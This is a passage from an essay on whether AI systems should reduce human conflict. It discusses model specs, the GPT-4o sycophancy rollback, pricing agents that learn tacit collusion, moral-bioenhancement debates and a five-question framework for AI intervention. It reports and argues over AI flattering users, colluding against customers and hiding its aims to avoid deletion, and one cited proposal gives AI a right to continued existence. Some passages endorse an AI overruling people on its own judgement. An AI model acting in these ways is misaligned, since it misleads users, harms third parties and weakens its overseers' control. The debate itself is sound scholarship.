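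Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so this undid about two and a half years of growth. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence and empathy for the other side did not measurably change. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall. The effects were small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and a platform that changed everyone's feed might also change what people post.

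Part of the narrower gap came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Suppose Ruth rates her party at 80 and Tom's at 20, a gap of 60. The gap shrinks to 50 whether she warms to his party by 10 degrees or cools toward her own by 10. A harmony objective would reward both changes equally, though the second could just mean she has become disillusioned with politics. Stray and colleagues reported the two ratings separately, and anyone using the gap to train an AI would need to do the same.

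### What developers ask of their models

The main developers do not ask their models to pursue harmony. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it. It may choose kind words but should not mislead anyone, or be vague to avoid an argument. On divisive political questions, it should present each side's case fairly and normally keep its own opinion to itself, as a human mediator would, but it should still state clear facts that some people won't like. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason for themselves.

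The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contain similar rules. A model should be a firm sounding board rather than a source of praise, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. An OpenAI model that decided on its own to talk Ruth out of her complaint, to keep the peace at the factory, would break that last rule.

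The case is harder if the factory's managers tell the model to do it. Anthropic lets businesses that use Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against the people it is talking to. An instruction to hide the complaints procedure from Ruth would clearly break that rule. An instruction to suggest an informal chat with Tom first might be sensible advice, or it might put her off complaining, like the sentence on the complaints page. Anthropic also says that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, so its general rules may not settle how a purpose-built mediator would behave.

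Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days, although it had already told its models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. The models Cheng and colleagues tested included some from both companies.

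### Harmony as a stated goal

Two Chinese statements of AI principles from 2019 name harmony as a goal, but neither calls for AI to reduce the number of quarrels between people. In June, an expert committee set up by the Chinese government published eight principles for AI. The first, "harmony and friendliness", calls for AI to serve human well-being and promote harmony between people and machines. The Beijing AI Principles, issued a few weeks earlier by a group of Chinese research institutes, universities and companies, use "harmony and cooperation" to mean working together on governance and avoiding a malicious race to build AI.

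China's experience with harmony as a domestic policy is a better guide to what such a target could do. In the 2000s its leaders promised a "harmonious society", and internet users soon joked that censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. Citizens with a grievance against local officials could take a petition to Beijing, and the central government ranked local governments partly by how many of their residents did so. Officials could improve their ranking by dealing with grievances, but many instead sent men to intercept petitioners on the way. Human Rights Watch documented in 2009 that some petitioners were held in unofficial "black jails". The government dropped the rankings in 2013. Like the factory's mediator, these officials had found an easier way to reduce complaints than resolving them, and it too protected the people whom others were complaining about.

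The Confucian tradition has its own objection to this kind of harmony. According to the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, a good person harmonises without merely agreeing, and a petty person agrees without harmonising. An older story in the *Zuo zhuan*, a chronicle of early China, illustrates the difference. When the ruler of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is in perfect harmony with him, his minister Yan Ying replies that the man only agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, in which the cook balances vinegar, salt and plums against the fish, and says that nobody would eat a soup seasoned with more water. Likewise, when a ruler approves of a flawed plan, a good minister points out the flaw.

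The courtier behaves much like a sycophantic chatbot, and by Yan Ying's standard he fails at harmony. The modern philosopher Chenyang Li builds on such passages to argue that Confucian harmony requires difference and even some tension. An AI with this goal would want Ruth to speak up about the night shifts. But in Yan Ying's analogy, a cook still decides how to combine the ingredients of the soup, and his minister corrects the ruler to help him govern well. Ruth might also want the power to refuse the result, which the story doesn't give anyone.

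*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) also gives preventing conflict as one reason to treat some AI systems as persons, with particular rights and duties. The paper describes a hypothetical family that keeps an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The AI helps settle disputes by the principles she held. The family might accept its rulings more readily than a stranger's. But a granddaughter who had always disagreed with those principles would keep losing disputes because of them for decades.

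Another of their examples needs much less agreement. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle by Māori people, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor, but does not claim that it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues see this as a practical way to govern the river where two legal traditions meet. People who regard it as an ancestor and people who regard it as a waterway can now take their disputes to the same courts without first agreeing on what a river is.

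### When each side has its own agent

An AI that serves only one side may increase conflict. If Ruth and Tom each discuss the night shifts with a flattering chatbot, both may become more convinced they are right and less willing to apologise. Agents that can also act for them could make matters worse, because disputes would be so easy to start.

Suppose Ruth has ten minor complaints a year about Tom. She has an even chance of winning each one, and a win would gain her 2 and lose him 2, so a complaint is worth 1 to her on average. Writing one takes an effort of 3, so she sends none. With an AI agent the effort falls to 0.1, and she sends all ten. Tom loses an average of 1 in concessions and another 0.5 in worry on each complaint. If his agent sends ten back, the concessions cancel out, and each of them ends the year 6 worse off than if neither had complained. Each complaint still benefits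 its sender on average, and whoever stopped first would keep making concessions without winning any in return.

Scarcity can have a similar effect. In 2017 Joel Leibo and other DeepMind researchers trained simple agents to collect apples in a game where each could temporarily knock the other out. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but attacked much more often when apples were scarce. Those agents were trained only on the game, while today's can read a contract or propose a compromise. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, even though Claude does not represent that side. Two agents that did this might find out within minutes that Ruth minds working Fridays and Tom minds working Sundays.

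Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. The economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues reported in 2020 that simple pricing programs competing in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised prices again. If Ruth and Tom went back to selling cheese and let such programs set their prices, an AI aiming at harmony would count the end of their price war as a success, even though their customers would pay more, as they do under a cartel.

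## Which conflicts should be reduced, and who should decide?

An AI that mistakes a cartel's lack of competition for peace needs a better way to choose which conflicts to reduce. Philosophers who write about improving human nature face a similar problem, since a drug that made people gentler might also take away something they need. These philosophers have a useful rule for deciding when to interfere with an evolved trait, but they disagree sharply about who may do so.

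### Why are people not gentler already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest that anyone who wants to improve a healthy human trait should first ask why people have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Attempts to improve something as complicated as a human being often backfire, and natural selection would probably have made any change that looks easy and purely beneficial long ago. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to this challenge.

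Conditions may have changed since a trait evolved. Fast blood clotting saved lives when wounds were common, but it also raises the risk of heart trouble, so some people now do better on low doses of aspirin. A quick temper may be similar, since a herder needs it less once the police recover stolen cattle. Evolution adapts slowly to such changes. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raised reproductive success by 10 percent would take about 2,300 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 0.1 percent, it would take 230,000 years. But this answer doesn't work where conditions haven't changed, as in many prisons.

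Alternatively, people may value something other than leaving descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could easily have produced a similar substance, so extra compassion presumably left people with fewer descendants. Perhaps compassionate people could not credibly threaten "savage retaliation", or spared enemies who later came back, or gave away more than they got in return. The rest of society might welcome these effects, so the drug passes the test.

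I think a proposal to reduce aggression passes Bostrom and Sandberg's test too easily, because the threat of retaliation also helps victims get compensation. They warn that a trait may have survived for more than one reason, so finding one doesn't guarantee that a change will work.

The third possibility is that evolution had no way to make the change. Peacocks would probably be better off if they all had smaller tails, but a peacock that was the only one to grow a small tail would find no mate. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine peafowl solving this by agreeing on plainer plumage. Hawks and doves are stuck in the same way. People can escape this by agreeing to punish fighting, but not by calming only those who volunteer.

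Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, compare the rule to Chesterton's fence. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what the fence is for, and says he may then be allowed to destroy it. Both rules require anyone who wants a change to understand what is already there first, but neither forbids the change.

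But anger differs from a fence, which somebody built for a purpose that people may well still share. Nobody designed anger, and natural selection favoured it only if it helped people leave descendants. Learning what an aggressive trait evolved to do can therefore be a reason to get rid of it, for instance if it helped men coerce women. Removing anger may also be harder to reverse than removing a fence, which people can quickly rebuild.

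Chesterton was writing about laws and institutions, so his rule also covers customs that biology can't explain. An AI that stopped a Nuer chief's mock battle, for example, might also prevent the settlement that the battle makes possible.

### Changing people before they destroy each other

Even if a gentler population would be good, someone needs the right to bring it about. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that the need for moral enhancement is urgent enough to justify looking for biological methods. They say human moral feelings suit small groups whose simple tools couldn't hurt people far away. Since the mid-20th century, a few states have had the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. In this century, millions of people may gain that power through engineered diseases and other technology. Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm"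 for making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever.

They add that causing harm is easier than doing good. Most people with a car could kill several others today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, but releasing a modified strain at the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster. They doubt that education alone can make people safe enough, so they want research into moral bioenhancement, their term for using drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In an earlier paper, they argued that such treatments should be compulsory if they were safe and effective.

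In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) rejects much of this. He points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane with 290 people aboard in December 2009. Schuringa probably saved everyone in a few moments. Persson and Savulescu fairly reply that such opportunities are very rare. But Schuringa used force, and a treatment that made everyone shrink from violence might have stopped him from acting.

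Harris has a similar worry about hostile feelings. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Strawson, he argues that people cannot be moral without some strong aversions, such as an aversion to someone who tortures the people they love. He doubts that any treatment could weaken only the bad aversions, though he would welcome one that did. Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that they want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to, which also requires good judgement.

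A bigger problem for Persson and Savulescu's argument is that even a very effective treatment could leave many dangerous people. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would release a deadly disease if they could. A treatment that changed the minds of nine in ten would still leave 800, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Making people kinder could also help in other ways, since more of them might report a dangerous neighbour, but it would not give the near-certainty that a threat to all life seems to demand. Harris (2016) notes in *Moral Blindness* that Persson and Savulescu first wrote of ensuring that catastrophe does not happen, and later of giving people better motives.

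The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) points out that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, the officials in charge of improving them will be too.

### The God Machine

A machine could in theory give the certainty that a drug cannot. In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine a computer that watches everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. If Ruth were about to decide to kill Tom, she would change her mind or forget the idea, without noticing that anything had happened. The machine would prevent only very serious wrongs, such as murder, torture and rape. It would not prevent petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse. Savulescu and Persson do not expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever,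 but they want to know whether people have good reasons for disliking it.

Harris thinks they do. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people cannot do wrong, they are not choosing to do right, and he sees no virtue in doing what you must. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* adds that, with the machine in place, people could not properly praise others, or themselves, for refraining from an atrocity. After a furious quarrel, Tom would never know whether Ruth had decided to spare him or the machine had stopped her.

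Savulescu and Persson answer that the absence of victims of serious crime would outweigh any loss of freedom (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate). Victims lose freedom too, since a murder takes away every choice the dead person would have made. Even someone who cared only about freedom would therefore have a reason to want the machine. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds that people who defend the freedom to do wrong still have to explain why that freedom is worth more than good behavior.

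Persson and Savulescu also argue that most people would lose very little. Somebody who happily stays in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays there freely. In the same way, if Ruth never thinks of killing Tom, the machine never interferes with her. Harris replies that a person whose government has secretly cancelled their passport has lost something even if they never try to travel. He also imagines the machine secretly replacing the painkillers that a very ill person has saved up in case life becomes unbearable. I think these examples show that an unused freedom can be valuable, but not that the freedom to murder is.

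A stronger objection applies whether or not that freedom is valuable. Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry* borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine that can stop Ruth from deciding to murder could also stop her from deciding to vote, so it has power over her even while it does nothing. Sparrow contrasts this with moral education, in which a teacher has to be ready to give reasons and the pupil may have a better argument. He expects governments would be more likely to use such technology to make people docile than to make them good.

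Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review what the machine prevents. It could reclassify borderline acts, but it could never permit the killing or torture of innocent people, or ban certain other acts. If members were about to change these limits, the machine would stop them. The limits would protect people from a murderous majority, but any mistake in them would be permanent, and the members would be supervising a machine that could change their minds.

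Savulescu is more cautious about real technology in a recent interview, *To Be Human is to Be Better* (Savulescu and Giannopoulou, 2025). He would like researchers to explore an ankle bracelet that, when an adult is about to abuse a child, immobilises the adult until the police arrive. But he notes that real machines make mistakes, as courts do, and that misusing them could take away an enormous amount of people's freedom. He would not immobilise anyone for going to a protest about immigration.

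### Laws that people can break

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues against this kind of control in a different setting, the relationship between people and advanced AI systems. She thinks an AI that faces deletion unless it shares its makers' values will learn to hide its aims. She instead proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give qualifying AI systems a legal right to continued existence and ownership of the computing resources they need. In return, they would pay taxes and answer for any laws they broke.

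Her model is the way democracies treat their citizens. Laws regulate what people do through reasons, rewards and penalties, without intervening directly in their brains. She thinks laws shouldn't do that even if it were safe. People can still break the law, and she argues that this is why praise and blame make sense. She accepts that the contract cannot guarantee peace, because conflict is always possible between agents who live together.

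Sekatskaya does not apply this rule to quarrels between people, but a similar one could guide an AI that deals with them. The AI could offer Ruth a way to get compensation and remind her of the penalty for arson, and leave her anger alone. Sekatskaya expects AI systems that are punished for visible hostility to learn to conceal it, and the AI would have some reason to expect the same of people.

Persson and Savulescu worry about people who are ready to die, and rewards and penalties have little effect on such people. But there are ways to stop them without controlling minds. For example, a laboratory can lock up its smallpox samples, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous virus. These measures will not stop every attack, but neither would a moderately effective drug. The contract also depends on each side needing the other. Sekatskaya expects AI systems to need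 human power grids and supply chains, and to restrain one another. An AI system that no longer needed anyone would have less reason to keep to the contract.

Changing someone's mind is less troubling if that person asks for it. Sparrow accepts that people may use drugs to help themselves live up to their own standards. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* objects that even when the patient agrees, a treatment that works directly on attitudes bypasses reasoning and makes the patient a passive recipient. That seems too strict. If Peter keeps hitting people, thinks about it for a year and asks a doctor for help, he has already done the reasoning. His agreement would mean much less if a judge had offered him a choice between the drug and prison.

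Others will refuse on moral grounds. Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies, and expects anyone with a moral sense to turn it down, even for a reward. A man who thinks he owes his dead brother revenge may likewise refuse a drug that would calm him. An AI's goal of calming him doesn't justify treating his refusal as a symptom.

### Five questions before reducing a conflict

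These arguments suggest five questions to ask before an AI tries to reduce a conflict. The combination is the author's own, and nobody has tested it.

1. How grave is the harm, and can anyone repair it?
2. Who bears the harm, and did they accept the risk?
3. Does a substitute exist, and has anyone tried it in similar conditions?
4. Do the people affected agree to the change?
5. Could they undo it later?

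The answers can't simply be added up to give a score. Grave and permanent harm to people who never accepted the risk can justify stopping an act, even if the person committing it objects. It is a much weaker reason for changing that person's character, because the change would affect everything else they do and might be irreversible. When the harm is mild, the other answers must favour intervention much more strongly before an AI should step in, and the benefits of prevention must still outweigh its drawbacks.

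To answer the fourth question, the AI should ask real people whenever there is time. Extrapolated volition would rely on predicting what those people would want, and the appropriateness framework would rely on their community's norms. Either approach could miss someone who disagrees.

| | Lethal feud | Bystander's rebuke | Commercial rivalry | Banned protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death | Embarrassment | Lost income or a failed business | Delays, sometimes injuries |
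| Who bears it | Often relatives who have hurt nobody | Mainly the person rebuked | Rivals and their workers | Passers-by and marchers |
| Substitute | Compensation, through courts or mediators | Partial, such as helping the victim | Few for competition, many for sabotage | Petitions, courts and elections, if they work |
| Agreement | Many would stop if the other side did | The two people may disagree | Owners accept the rules when they enter the market | The government and the marchers disagree |
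| Can people undo the change? | Yes for surrendered guns, perhaps not for altered tempers | Hard if people lose the habit of speaking up | Yes, but inventions may never appear | Hard, because protest is one way to demand it |

**A lethal feud.** Suppose Tom's brother has killed Ruth's cousin, and each family has since killed two members of the other. An AI has good reason to carry offers between them, warn the next target and call the police. If a man is on his way to the other family's house with a loaded gun, it may lock the door against him without his consent. Compensation has ended many such feuds, but fighting has returned among the Enga, so a settlement may need continued support.

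The case becomes harder if the police favour Tom's family. Taking everyone's guns would then leave Ruth's family at the mercy of officers who dislike them. The families might agree to store their weapons with someone they both trust, who would return them if the promised protection failed. If they can't agree on anyone, the AI should still try to stop individual killings, but it would have a much weaker argument for disarming people who have good reason to be afraid.

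**A bystander's rebuke.** Ada sees Tom drop litter and tells him off. He is embarrassed for an hour, and he could have avoided it by using a bin. An AI should leave them alone, though it might correct Ada if she has blamed the wrong man. If a video of the rebuke leads thousands of strangers to harass Tom, the platform could stop recommending it. That would protect him without making Ada less willing to speak up.

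**Commercial rivalry.** Ruth can keep her cheese press, because Tom accepted the risk of losing customers when he went into business. His three employees had less say in taking that risk, and they have a strong claim to help finding other work. But an AI should stop Ruth if she tampers with Tom's milk, because he never agreed to that and the village can get better cheese without it.

**A banned protest.** The government bans a march against food prices, but 3,000 people march anyway and block a main road for an afternoon. This may do more harm than Ada's rebuke and less than a bankruptcy. An AI that considered only the harm and the law might stop the marchers from leaving home. But the government is the march's target, so it is a poor judge of whether the march should go ahead. The AI could keep a lane open for ambulances and stop a man with a petrol bomb. The police could still arrest marchers,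 who could then challenge the ban in court.

Persson and Savulescu's assembly might handle this case badly. In their scheme, the reason to prevent a borderline act grows stronger if people start committing it often. That makes sense for a kind of assault, but when people break a law in protest, their number may be evidence that the law is wrong, as mass drinking was during Prohibition.

The purpose of a march can also change the answers. If the 3,000 people intend to drive a minority out of its homes, the residents face a grave harm they never accepted, and the AI would have the same reason to protect them as it has in a feud.

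In all four cases, the AI can deal with particular acts without making anyone less angry. It may overrule the people involved to prevent a killing, sabotage or a fire-bombing, but not to prevent a rebuke, a better product or a peaceful march.

These conflicts also differ in who should decide. In a feud, the people who might die have a stronger claim to decide than the people who want revenge. Ada and Tom can settle their disagreement about the litter between themselves. A legislature can set the rules of competition, because customers and workers, as well as owners, have a stake in them. A court independent of the government should decide whether the ban on the protest is lawful. If no such court exists, the AI should let a peaceful march go ahead. Wrongly allowing the march would block the road only until evening, but a government that can prevent every march may be very hard to remove.
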